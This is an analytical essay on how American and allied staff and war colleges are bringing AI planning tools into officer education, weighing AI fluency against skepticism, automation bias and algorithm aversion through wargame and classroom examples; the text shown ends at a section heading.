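# Whether military colleges should teach officers AI fluency or skepticism

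## Officer schools, AI planning tools and two ways of misjudging advice

Staff colleges and war colleges teach experienced military officers to plan campaigns and run large headquarters. Since 2024 several American ones have let students plan with AI, and their teachers disagree about what the students should learn from it. Some want AI fluency, which is practised skill in getting useful work from the tools, including knowing what they are good for. Others would protect skepticism first, meaning the habit and ability to check a machine's recommendation, challenge it and reject it if necessary. A third group wants both, with some coursework kept free of AI. Most of the published debate is American.

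One exercise illustrates the disagreement. A major at a staff college has to plan a river crossing for a division and gives the scenario to an AI planner (software, now usually built on a large language model, that analyses a mission, proposes or compares plans, or plays out their results). A minute later the planner produces a course of action, the staff term for one of the alternative plans that a staff develops and compares for its commander. It has phases, a timeline, named units and the right vocabulary. The major can adopt, amend or reject it. The plan's polish doesn't help the major decide, because a language model writes up a bad plan as smoothly as a good one.

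*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team in a Pacific wargame at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. The team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team saw the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still sided with the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was a 2024 model, much weaker than what officers can use now. A better model might not have made that mistake, but it would not obviously stop a player from trusting the software after the team had seen the flaw.

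### The schools and their graduates

Professional military education (PME) is the schooling officers receive between assignments, as distinct from training in specific tasks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024) divides it into five levels. The first comes before an officer's commission. The primary level, for lieutenants and captains, is mostly tactical. The intermediate level, staff college, prepares majors and their naval equivalents to conduct operations and campaigns. The senior level, war college, teaches lieutenant colonels and colonels to develop and carry out military strategy. The fifth level, for generals and admirals, is largely about executive leadership.

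The main resident courses at both kinds of college are small and last about ten months. The Army War College teaches roughly 384 resident students a year, and about 482 more start its two-year distance course each summer. The policy sets a ratio of four students per teacher at staff colleges and 3.5 at war colleges. At those ratios, a teacher can, in principle, examine how a student arrived at a plan as well as the plan itself.

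Few officers attend these schools, but those who do have disproportionate influence. Staff college graduates fill the planning jobs in divisions, corps and joint commands. The policy states that it is essential for the officers most likely to become warfighting generals and admirals to attend a ten-month war college in residence. So officers who learn (or don't learn) to question an AI planner at these schools will write plans for large headquarters within a year or two, and some will later command those headquarters.

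Both sides of the dispute can cite the same policy. Under it, every joint program must cover disruptive technology, and graduates should be able to distinguish reliable from unreliable information. Colleges must also assess students, as far as possible, under the conditions in which they will later work. That seems to support examining students with an AI planner if every desk in a headquarters has one, but without one if an enemy can jam the network.

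### From mission to recommendation

The joint planning process is the American military's standard procedure for turning a problem into a plan. NATO's *AJP-5* is the counterpart for allied staffs. A planning team does the work. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes this team as a temporary group from across the staff, including operations, intelligence, logistics and communications. Doctrine lists seven steps, from starting the work to writing the order, and the argument about AI is mostly about the five in between.

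In mission analysis, the first step, the team works out what the higher headquarters wants, which tasks the order states or implies, what limits apply, what the enemy can do, and what the team must assume. An AI planner can read the order and background documents, list the tasks and draft a picture of the enemy. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), by the staff college instructors Edward Olson and John Yanikov, describes students who used AI to map an adversary's main source of strength and the weak points in the systems that support it. At the Marine Corps staff college, Chapa and Cantu found that students used their language model most at this step, and most readily outside their own specialty. An artillery officer in a logistics role, for example, was keen to consult it. This makes sense, since the model can supply logistics knowledge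 that an artilleryman lacks, but it also means that officers rely on it most where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

The team then develops courses of action. Doctrine requires each to be adequate to the mission, feasible with the time and resources available, acceptable in cost and risk, distinguishable from the others, and complete. The Donovan plan failed on feasibility. Software can produce alternatives far faster than a staff can. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), a study by an Italian army major, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action at once.

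The staff then tests each plan, usually in a wargame, by playing it move by move against an opponent who reacts and noting where it breaks down. An AI planner can play the enemy, keep the record or estimate losses and supply. Much of wargaming is arithmetic and geography, and Wilcox and Metcalf report that the language models in their 2025 experiments were unreliable at both.

Next the staff compares the remaining plans, typically by scoring them in a matrix against criteria such as speed, risk and strain on supply. An AI planner can fill in the matrix in seconds. The choice of criteria and weights often determines which plan wins, and that choice is easy to overlook in a finished matrix. Finally the staff recommends one plan, the commander approves, changes or refuses it, and the staff writes the order. Software can also draft the briefing and the order. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence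 and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture*, an Army War College study, Pfaff and Hickey (2025) expect the gains in speed to come from automating the shared picture of the battlefield and from using AI to analyse courses of action.

The order of the steps matters when deciding where to put human checks. If mission analysis produces a false assumption, every later course of action rests on it, and even a careful comparison of three plans that share the assumption will not expose it.

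### Following wrong advice, rejecting right advice

Deference means adopting a machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgment, and it is not a fault in itself. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the climb better than they can, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely.

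Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice, which becomes apparent when people follow advice that is wrong. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust that leads people to reject correct automated advice.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Mistaken rejection (algorithm aversion) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Mistaken acceptance (automation bias) | Sound rejection |

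Each label describes a tendency, so one bad call does not prove that an officer has it. An officer can weigh the evidence properly and still land in a mistaken cell by bad luck.

The top right cell deserves more attention than it gets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, place the USS *Vincennes* there. In 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. The crew may have rejected the system's output or misread it in the rush, but in either case, more trust in its data would have saved the aircraft.

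One kind of automation bias does not fit in the table. Researchers separate errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission are probably harder for planners to catch. In another Army War College exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, students wrote policy proposals for a crisis with China and left out Taiwan, and the AI tool's output never mentioned it. The students had missed Taiwan by themselves, so this is not a clean case of bias, but it does show that planners have no recommendation to accept or reject when a tool omits something.

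Neither "trust it more" nor "trust it less" is a good aim for a course, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI planner makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. An officer who follows every one makes 20 mistakes, all by accepting bad advice. If a course makes that officer more distrustful but no better at telling good advice from bad, so that he or she follows only half the recommendations, the officer will wrongly accept 10 and wrongly reject 40, making 50 mistakes instead of 20. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same course would cut the mistakes from 80 to 50. Whether more trust helps therefore depends on the tool, which may well change before the course ends.

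How much an officer trusts a tool is also a poor measure of how well the officer uses it. Suppose two officers each follow about 80 of the better tool's 100 recommendations. The first chooses which to follow at random, and so makes 32 mistakes by accepting 16 bad recommendations and rejecting 16 good ones. The second checks each one, catches 15 of the 20 bad recommendations and wrongly rejects 4 good ones, and so follows 81 and makes 9 mistakes. Their answers to a survey question such as "How much do you rely on the system?" would hardly differ.

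Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its accuracy warrants. The two officers show that getting this right on average is not enough. Reliance also has to vary with the kind of task and, ideally, with signs of trouble in the particular answer. This gets harder as the tools improve. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If that holds for AI planners, better tools will produce fewer bad plans, but officers will be less alert to those that remain.

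Planning is messier than the table for two reasons. First, the two mistakes differ in how much harm they do. Following a bad plan may lose a battalion, while rejecting a good one loses only its advantage, if any, over what the staff did instead. Second, there is no definite right answer for a river crossing, as there is for whether a blip is an airliner. Several plans may work, the best of them may fail through bad luck, and the major can always amend the machine's plan instead of following or rejecting it. A college can therefore measure the two errors much more easily in target recognition than in the work its students actually do.

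### Why the question became urgent in 2025 and 2026

Officers now have these tools whether or not a college provides them. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's in-house AI platform, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It ran on Google's Gemini until the department added ChatGPT and Grok around the start of September, an expansion that covers a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The ChatGPT version may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Later that month officials counted more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil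 saw more than 2 million users in one week*) and about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

Daily and weekly counts can't be compared directly, and none of these figures measures how many people plan operations on the platform. In June, officials boasted of a more routine use, generating reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Still, a major who starts staff college now has quite likely already used a language model at work, so a college that wants to keep AI out of an exercise has to do so deliberately.

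Senior leaders are also pushing for AI adoption. In 2025 the Secretary of the Army directed the service to put AI into its command and control nodes, the places from which commanders direct operations, to speed up decisions. The Small Wars Journal article links the staff college's new teaching to that directive. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has since set up a task force to accelerate adoption, which is already working with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*. Many staff college graduates go to divisions and corps next.

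Kahn and colleagues, relying on a published account from 2026, write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. Maven combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. It brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and it helped American forces strike thousands of targets in a short time. Targeting is a narrower job than choosing between campaign plans, but the officer at the end of the process faces the same decision as the major, with much less time to think and fewer colleagues to ask. Kahn and colleagues also note that, before the war, the XVIII Airborne Corps had used Maven with twenty people to match the output of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq.

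## What staff and war colleges have taught and tried

American colleges have mostly added AI planning software to existing exercises and offered a few short courses on how it works. The public accounts come almost entirely from the instructors involved or the colleges' press offices, and none includes a test of whether students got better at telling good machine advice from bad. The accounts are more useful as records of what students had to do with the software and what their teachers counted as success.

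### The Fort Leavenworth wargame

The fullest account concerns a wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, on November 12, 2025. Two instructors, Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, built the software with a handful of students. They and four of those students described the wargame in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal. Building the software took a little over a week and cost nothing extra, according to *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an article from the college's press office.

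The team built an AI agent, a language model with instructions and documents for one job, on the Army's Vantage data platform. Its documents included the exercise scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy, and tables giving the odds that a missile destroys its target. Because language models handle maps badly, the team laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map so that students could describe locations in text. A spreadsheet with a fixed format held each unit's location, task and purpose. The team also wrote and tested prompts that made the agent reply in standard tables. The agent could take in 128,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, though Hauck's article gives this as "128,000 different data points". When the game exceeded that limit, officers had to supply the background again.

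Thirty-two students, four of them international officers, took part in two staff groups of 16. They had two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding the output. Over three days they developed courses of action for a joint task force that had to defeat a strong adversary's defences in the Indo-Pacific and reopen access by sea. They then played out the plans with the agent as umpire.

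In each turn, the staff sections entered their moves in the spreadsheet and an operator submitted them with a short prompt. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, including estimated losses, new positions, fuel stocks and new intelligence. The officers conferred for 60 to 90 seconds to check the result, corrected it where they thought it was wrong, and began the next turn. Each turn took about 20 minutes.

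The 32 officers, in two groups, played nine turns in under three hours. Conventional teams working in parallel managed one or two, and Hauck gives about two as the average for a full day of wargaming with dice. The builders call this a fivefold gain, but they write that both groups completed nine turns "in total", which leaves it unclear whether the groups played one game or two. If each group ran its own game, each played four or five turns, little more than double the conventional two. A single game fits the timing better, since nine turns of 20 minutes take three hours. In that case the gain is as large as the builders say, but they may be comparing all 32 officers with teams half that size.

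The builders also argue that the nine turns should count as 900, because the agent ran hundreds of random draws inside each one. That is too generous, because repeated draws show how much luck affects one set of moves but don't make the staff react to an enemy who has just reacted to them, as an extra turn does. Even with only nine turns, the students got more of that practice than the conventional teams did. They had time to test alternate plans as well as the preferred ones, and to start working out what would happen if contamination closed a logistics hub.

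It is less clear whether their plans were better. Senior observers judged them comparable to the work of an experienced theatre headquarters, but the builders don't say who the observers were, what standard they applied, or whether they knew which teams had used AI. The builders also report that students with the agent identified 40 percent more risks and branches (prepared variations on a plan) than the conventional teams, but they don't explain how these were counted. The conventional teams were also not a proper comparison group. Nothing is public about who was in them or how the college chose them. At least three of the student builders were in the two staff groups that used the software, so enthusiasm and familiarity could explain part of the difference.

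The evidence on checking has the same gap. The officers overruled the agent when it underestimated the lethality of an enemy missile salvo, made loss estimates that were too optimistic, and moved supply units without orders. But the builders give no count of these corrections, and nobody looked for errors that got through. The huddles lasted only 90 seconds, while reading 800 to 1,200 words at 240 words a minute takes three to five minutes. The officers may have divided the text among themselves or read it beforehand, but they would still have had time only to notice that a number looked odd, not to work out where it came from.

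One point in the software's favour is that in the sixth turn the agent flagged a critical fuel shortage at a staging base, which the students responsible for supply had not noticed. A tired staff can easily miss such a shortage, and a major who has seen an agent catch one has good reason to use an agent again. It is unclear whether anyone checked the fuel figures, though the officers had to correct some of the agent's loss estimates.

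On balance, the exercise rewarded production. The builders measured turns, data points and the density of the planning spreadsheet, all of which go up when officers accept output quickly. But they also took checking seriously, and want the college to teach every field-grade officer (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels) to build agents, write prompts, and quickly validate and override output. Captain Regina Ebell, one of the student builders, told Hauck she had learned not to accept the first answer. Another, Captain Tyree Meadows, said that AI "is not something you can simply offload thinking to".

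The builders wanted AI-enabled wargaming to become the default in every planning exercise at the college from the 2026–27 academic year. They think a motivated faculty team could copy their wargame with three to five days of preparation. That estimate may be optimistic, because Joyce had co-founded an AI company in 2023 and not every faculty has someone with that experience.

### A language model as the higher headquarters

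Leavenworth had already given a language model a bigger role during the 2025 school year. For two weeks, 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division in a simulated war that included a river crossing. A division takes its orders and much of its intelligence from a corps, but a single Medical Service officer with little experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection had to play the corps. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by college instructor Thad Weist, describes how the faculty used a model on Vantage to fill the gap.

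The model drew on one collection of documents containing Army doctrine and the corps order, and another containing the division's own briefings, map locations, collection plan and target lists. It used these to generate updates on the enemy, damage reports after strikes, and news of the neighbouring divisions. When a sister division fell 12 hours behind in the exercise, the model produced two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the units. It also added a mass migration to the scenario, causing unrest behind the division's lines and giving work to specialists who might have had none in a simpler exercise.

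Weist's favourite result came on the third day, when the model, which the faculty had been feeding its own summaries, began to project the enemy's order of march and likely objectives five days ahead. Weist credits this to iterative learning. The same process can compound mistakes, because a wrong guess in one summary becomes source material for the next. Weist also reports that intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, now averaged 20. This isn't obviously an improvement. A real division staff may well receive 20 pages a day from its corps, but faculty who supply that many in an exercise ought to check whether anyone reads them, and Weist gives no figures on that.

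This exercise gave students plenty to plan against but very little reason to question the model's output. When a model generates the higher headquarters' reports in a simulation, those reports are the facts of the game. If a report lists a rocket battery as destroyed, the battery is destroyed, and a student can catch a mistake only if two reports contradict each other. The officer running the corps cell was best placed to challenge the model but, by Weist's account, was not an expert in the subjects it covered. Weist lists that as an advantage, since one non-specialist could produce guidance across several fields.

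Weist's article recommends the method but is unusually frank about its risks, which include plausible errors in damage assessments, a tendency in language models to escalate, and automation bias among staff officers short of time. Weist also warns of "voluminous but shallow products" and calls for validation and human oversight. Weist also proposes using the method to give a battalion staff more practice when no real headquarters is free to take part, which makes good sense. To teach skepticism with it, the faculty would probably have to plant false reports and see who noticed.

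### The Marine Corps trial

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College could choose whether to use a software assistant, and they often ignored it. Chapa and Cantu, a teacher and a graduate of the college, ran the trial during four of the five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. They gave the tool to "a small number of students" without saying how many. Their evidence comes from student surveys and from usage rates provided by the tool's supplier.

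Usage peaked during mission analysis and then fell. Chapa and Cantu explain this with a distinction from Marine planning manuals between divergent thinking, which produces new ideas, and convergent thinking, which sorts them. Mission analysis calls for more divergent thinking, and language models are good at generating possibilities. The few students who kept using the tool in later steps rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu tentatively suggest that persisting led to better answers. Students who were getting poor answers could equally have given up, leaving the satisfied ones to rate the tool in the survey.

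It is also hard to tell why students consulted the model more readily outside their own specialty. In the early exercises, teams were small and students often had unfamiliar jobs. In the last and largest exercise, many worked in their own field and found the model's output redundant. But they also had more colleagues around them, and Chapa and Cantu separately report that students tended to ask each other instead of the model. An artillery officer may have stopped asking the model about logistics because a logistics officer was now sitting nearby. The trial can't separate the effect of working in a familiar field from that of having more colleagues to ask. Its models were also much weaker than current ones, so a specialist who found their output redundant in 2025 might not find it so today.

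Many students were eager at first but became frustrated when they couldn't get anything useful from their prompts. Chapa and Cantu conclude that the planning team has to change, because access to a tool is not enough. They would train a small share of each team to coach the others, write prompt templates in advance, and require teams to use AI output at set points, such as initial mission analysis, course-of-action comparison and risk assessment.

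Required use would keep students from ignoring the software, but whether it would teach judgment depends on what happens at each of those points. Chapa and Cantu want officers to compare their own analysis with the model's recommendations, which gives officers who have already done the analysis something to judge the model by. They also suggest prompt templates that officers can use to have the model evaluate their work. They don't propose requiring officers to check the model's work, or an AI-free checkpoint, a graded task that students must complete without AI. The proposal therefore mainly rewards use, although Chapa and Cantu say they judged the trial by whether students wrestled with the tool and made mistakes, not by whether the plans were flawless.

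Chapa and Cantu treat students' conversations with each other as competition for the software and want to correct the habit, but there is also a case for it. Students who argue a question out among themselves are practising staff work, and one of them may know something that isn't in any document. A teacher more worried about students deferring to the software might welcome these conversations.

The university that runs the college has since set out a broader plan in *The Next School of War*, by its president and one of its professors (Tracy and Jensen, 2026). Each school will continue to experiment in its own way, but Tracy and Jensen argue that the US Defense Department's mandated broad adoption of generative AI and the Marine Corps' online training need to be accompanied by more deliberate classroom work and "spaces for critique and reflection". Students are to learn how models work and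 which problems in a modern campaign the models can and cannot solve. That is closer to a course in questioning AI than anything in the 2024–25 trial, but it is still only a plan. Tracy and Jensen admit that it is too early to say whether their wider reforms, most of which concern classified teaching and wargaming, have worked.

### Courses on how the software works

Leavenworth's new elective, AI Basics, addresses the problem the Marines ran into, that enthusiastic officers can't do much with AI without skill. Williams and Joyce, the instructors behind the November wargame, designed it after noticing how unevenly their students used AI. Hauck (2026), in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, reports that 130 students took the 48-hour course in its first year. Nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. They included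 chaplains, medical officers and military police as well as the intelligence and signals officers one would expect.

The course opened with a question about how many students knew how their rifle worked. The first part covered how developers build and train language models, what tokens are, and how a model takes in data. In the second part, each student built an agent for a real problem, often one from the student's next unit. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda of Zambia built one that helps soldiers understand doctrine. Major Andrew Fletcher, a civil affairs officer, built one to handle the growing amount of information that small detachments collect, and took it to a new battalion.

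Knowing how a model works should help an officer question it. Someone who understands that it produces likely text, and that it can lose the start of a long document, has some idea where to look for errors. But the finished product was a working agent, and the instructors describe their graduates as "Soldier Developers" who will spread the skill through the force. Fletcher described learning to see information "in a way that can be made use of by AI". That is a useful skill, but it is different from learning to see what the AI has left out. Hauck mentions no assignment in which students had to find the faults in someone else's agent, though one would be easy to add.

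Williams said that some of the elective's early lessons would move into the first lessons of the common core, which every student takes. Joyce expected the number of students graduating with AI proficiency to nearly triple the following year.

The School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains selected officers as planners at Leavenworth, ran a shorter AI module in July 2025, with three lessons over three days and ten and a half classroom hours. Yandura (2025) explains in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* that six students from the outgoing class, with two faculty mentors, wrote the module for the next class, and that the faculty adopted their draft almost unchanged. It covered the theory and ethics of AI, the use of tools such as CamoGPT and Ask Sage, and the leadership of organisations that rely on AI.

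Ethics and theory gave the students some reasons for doubt, but the results that Yandura, who teaches at the school, chose to report all point away from it. Some students began as skeptics, and the article presents their change of mind as a success. Major Stuart Allgood's thinking about AI had changed by the end of the first day. Major Callum Knight, a British intelligence officer, went from regarding AI as "just a data point" to calling it an imperative. Both may have underrated the tools at first and ended up better calibrated. But a course can change people's minds about a technology in three days without making them better at spotting its mistakes, and Yandura offers no evidence that the students improved at that. The school planned to put AI into its next operational exercise.

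The Naval War College has been the most open about what it wants to reward. In June 2026 it honoured two majors who had spent more than 300 hours coding a classified AI tool that estimates the likely outcomes of different courses of action. Its president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, said the college was "rewarding AI-first re-conceptions of the legacy approaches", according to the college. Michael O'Hara, a dean there, said the project built on classroom learning and did not replace it. That July, the college held AI workshops for incoming students, with talks on topics including cybersecurity and law.

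### Teaching the teachers

Instructors who don't use AI tools themselves are badly placed to teach either fluency or skepticism. Army War College professors Kelly Ihme and Matt Rasmussen start from that point in *Embracing the Inevitable* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). They train colleagues to use general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, and they care more about regular practice than about which product a teacher picks.

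Most of the uses they recommend save time or increase output. A teacher can have AI turn readings into summaries, quizzes, podcasts and mind maps, draft lesson plans, or soften the tone of written criticism so that a student is more likely to accept it. Cupp similarly used generative AI at Leavenworth to write reading summaries and exercise scenarios for a logistics course, and found that it increased the amount of content instructors delivered.

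Ihme and Rasmussen also suggest having students look for biases, inaccuracies and possible improvements in a piece of AI-generated text. This is the clearest example the American colleges have described of a task in which students succeed by finding fault with the AI's work. Ihme and Rasmussen don't say how often they set it or whether it counts towards a grade. Text with enough faults for the exercise may also be getting harder to find, now that examiners at the US Army War College have given ChatGPT an A-minus on the college's comprehensive examination.

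Teachers also need to know what AI use they may allow. A War on the Rocks essay that favours open use in class describes school rules ranging from bans to ad hoc permission, and reports that some students were told they could lose credit for using AI at all. With rules this inconsistent, a major could plausibly build AI agents in one course and have to hide using a chatbot in the next.

Faculty at the U.S. Naval War College seem to want help with AI. The college reported that a July 2026 conference, which began as a small gathering to share teaching practice, drew 265 registrations, some from other military schools. Amanda Rosen, one of the organisers, said that newcomers mostly valued AI for efficiency and for "offloading menial tasks", and that it also made new kinds of teaching possible.

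### Colleges outside the United States

According to its announcements, Britain's staff college teaches officers both to use AI and to be critical of it. The redesigned Advanced Command and Staff Course includes AI as a theme throughout, covering operational implications, academic integrity, critical use and authorship (Defence Academy, 2025). Earlier that year, the college encouraged students to use language models in a three-week research project (Defence Academy, *Advanced Command and Staff Course symposium explores key defence concepts*, 2025). An AI company hosted a two-day seminar for more senior officers, which emphasised adoption (Defence Academy, *Minister backs innovation at technology and AI seminar*, 2026). None of these announcements includes results.

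The most informative foreign trial took place in Norway in June 2025. Three teams of master's students planned for the same scenario. One used NATO's method without AI, one used NATO's method with AI, and one used a method based on design thinking with AI. The Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) reports greater creativity, better support for decisions and less mental workload with AI. The design team used the software less because its format didn't suit their method. Unlike the American trials, this one deliberately included a team without AI for comparison, but with only one team per method, any difference could come from the people. Less mental workload is also a doubtful benefit in a school, because students may learn by doing that work.

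NATO's institutions have mostly discussed AI education. The NATO Defense College's *Revolutionizing Military Education with AI* (2025) summarises a conference of commandants that urged widespread AI fluency and insisted that AI should not replace human judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, Combes (2025) at the Baltic Defence College lists open questions, including how to measure whether AI improves education. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) argues that training in campaign planning is not yet designed to develop AI competence, and calls for mandatory pauses for reflection in exercises to counter automation bias.

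Little solid information is public about German or Australian courses. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that more than a dozen German staff college students joined a 2026 exercise at Leavenworth that used AI for planning products, and The Cove, an Australian Army site, has published a competition essay on AI-written plans. Neither shows what officers are taught in Germany or Australia. On China, the journal issue that Combes introduces includes a study of Chinese military writing, which envisages fusing humans and machines by 2050 and beyond. That is a theory of future war and doesn't show what Chinese colleges teach their officers about AI now.

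## The case for fluency

James Lacey, who holds a chair in war studies at Marine Corps University, wants officers to use AI in everything they do at school. In *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom*, Lacey (2025) argued that students will use the tools regardless of the rules, because teachers can't monitor or control it, and that they will need the tools in their next jobs. He answered critics who fear that officers will lose the ability to write by saying that AI will do most of their professional writing anyway. He also disagreed that officers will stop thinking, arguing that using AI well makes them think harder because it can challenge an assumption or argue the other side at any hour.

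By November he was less patient with the critics. In Small Wars Journal's *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (2025), he wrote that every war college student is nearly 40 or older, can already read and write, and knows that AI makes things up. Nearly all of them have worked without AI for their whole careers, so he sees no point in a school making them first prove they can. He also argued that AI teaches the basics faster, which frees time for the history, planning exercises and wargames that build judgment. He made the same case for "all AI, all the time" in March 2026 on a special operations podcast, which Small Wars Journal's *JSOU's SOF Professional Podcast* (2026) summarises.

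### Lacey's classroom

In the 2024–25 academic year, Lacey let students at the Marine Corps War College use AI without limits in the classes he controlled. One team wrote a 6,000-word essay on the Philadelphia campaign of 1777 almost entirely with AI. The students used different products for research, outlining and drafting, and ChatGPT to join the parts. Another team turned its research into an essay, 20 slides and speaking notes in under half an hour. Lacey built a chatbot from Xi Jinping's speeches and biography so that students could play against a simulated Chinese leader in wargames.

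He announced that he would stop grading writing the following year. A finished essay no longer shows who did the thinking, and his own article is an example. He writes that it may be his last essay without AI help, but in a note at the end he discloses that ChatGPT drafted parts of it, especially the conclusion. Students would still write for some projects, using AI heavily, and would hand in a list of their prompts so that he could follow their reasoning.

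A list of prompts is weak evidence of reasoning because it shows what a student asked but not what the student did with the answer. A student can also have one chatbot write clever questions for another. Anthony Joyce, one of the instructors behind the Leavenworth wargame, proposes a better version of the idea in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He would grade the student's whole conversation with the AI along with the product, which would at least show whether the student challenged a weak answer.

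Lacey's main replacement for graded writing is the tutorial. He planned to split each seminar of 15 or 16 into two groups of seven or eight, small enough that no student could avoid taking part. Students would teach themselves beforehand from a folder of class notes, whole books in place of single chapters, AI-generated study guides and podcasts, and a chatbot built for the topic. Lacey would talk for 10 or 15 minutes and then leave most of the discussion to them.

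This is probably the soundest part of his scheme, because an officer who has read only a summary will struggle to defend an argument against a teacher and half a dozen colleagues. But oral assessment has weaknesses too. Lacey describes a student who prepared for the end-of-semester oral examination by having AI analyse Lacey's online writings, predict the questions and draft short answers. The list included all four questions Lacey asked. He doesn't say how long the list was or how well the student did, but an examiner in that position would need to ask unexpected follow-up questions to find out what the student knew.

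Tutorials also take a lot of teaching time. In April Lacey wrote that assessment would depend on "hugely increasing contact with students". In November he predicted that AI would let the schools teach more students with fewer teachers, and he withdrew his earlier assurance that it would not replace the civilian professors. It is hard to see how the schools could increase contact with fewer teachers, since two tutorials take twice as much of a teacher's time as one seminar unless the sessions get shorter.

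### The evidence for Lacey's claims

Lacey's claim that students use AI regardless of the rules was probably right, but his evidence was weak. He cited 88 percent for civilian college students, but for officers he had only his own belief, "after querying many dozens of students", that well over half used AI in some form. Devine and Graham (2026), in *Change or Just Cheating?*, support him from their experience as an Army instructor and a recent graduate. They describe officers who use AI for essays and theses despite restrictions, some of whom admitted spending more time fooling AI detectors than composing their own thoughts. They concede that hard evidence is limited because such cheating is difficult to prove. The rapid spread of GenAI.mil has since made Lacey's claim much easier to believe.

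His evidence that AI deepens study is his students' own reports. At the start of the 2025–26 year he taught two classes, about four hours in all, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user supplies. He later asked the students for notes on how they were using AI. Some had it critique their understanding of a class discussion, or check his claims while he was still teaching. One built a chain of agents that followed the news and proposed changes to national strategy documents. Other agents, imitating the president and two cabinet secretaries, then commented on the proposals. Several students wrote that AI had improved their thinking, and one warned against using it as "the easy button".

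These students were writing to a professor whose enthusiasm they knew, for an article he was preparing, and nobody tested their thinking before or after. Their notes show that four hours of teaching was enough to get officers building things, but are much weaker evidence about how the officers used the time they saved. Lacey says that critical thinking requires intense reading, because people need a large store of knowledge to test assumptions against. Yet almost every student reported using AI to summarise the assigned readings, and Lacey doesn't report whether they then read the full texts. If they didn't, AI replaced the reading he considers essential instead of adding to their study.

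He bases the larger claim that AI can teach the basics in a fraction of the time on a Harvard study of AI tutors for physics students and on the Alpha School in Austin, Texas, where children learn from software for two hours a day and score very highly on tests. He calls the scores astonishing even after controlling for the school's wealthy intake, but gives no analysis that controls for it. Software can also mark a child's arithmetic far more reliably than it can mark an officer's campaign plan.

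Lacey claims that no officer is surrendering judgment to AI, but he offers no support beyond his own confidence, and there are counterexamples. In the Army War College wargame, one player sided with the software after the team had found the flaw in its plan. Devine and Graham describe AI-written papers from officers that contained bizarre reasoning, incorrect citations and factual errors. Those officers presumably knew that AI makes mistakes, but they either missed these or didn't check for them.

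Lacey's argument from age and experience is better, though it suits war colleges more than staff colleges, whose students are younger. It also fits poorly with his remarks on writing. In April he complained about a colleague who spent up to 20 hours a week teaching students to write. In November he wrote that current programs do almost nothing to improve reading and writing. Both could be true if the colleague's teaching has no effect, but he gives no evidence of that.

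In one of his anecdotes, Lacey gave an AI tool a few sentences on how he grades, ran 30 old student papers through it, and found that it matched his grade on every one. Joyce's team at Leavenworth ran a proper blind test of Athena, an AI grading assistant, on 50 exams that teachers had already marked. Athena came within five percentage points of the teacher's mark on 84 percent of the exams, and the average difference was 2.6 points. That is close agreement, but weaker than Lacey's perfect score suggests. Lacey doesn't say how widely his grades varied, and matching them would be easy if most papers had earned one of two marks. Both comparisons used the teacher's mark as the standard, so neither shows that the AI graded well.

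### Jensen's battle labs

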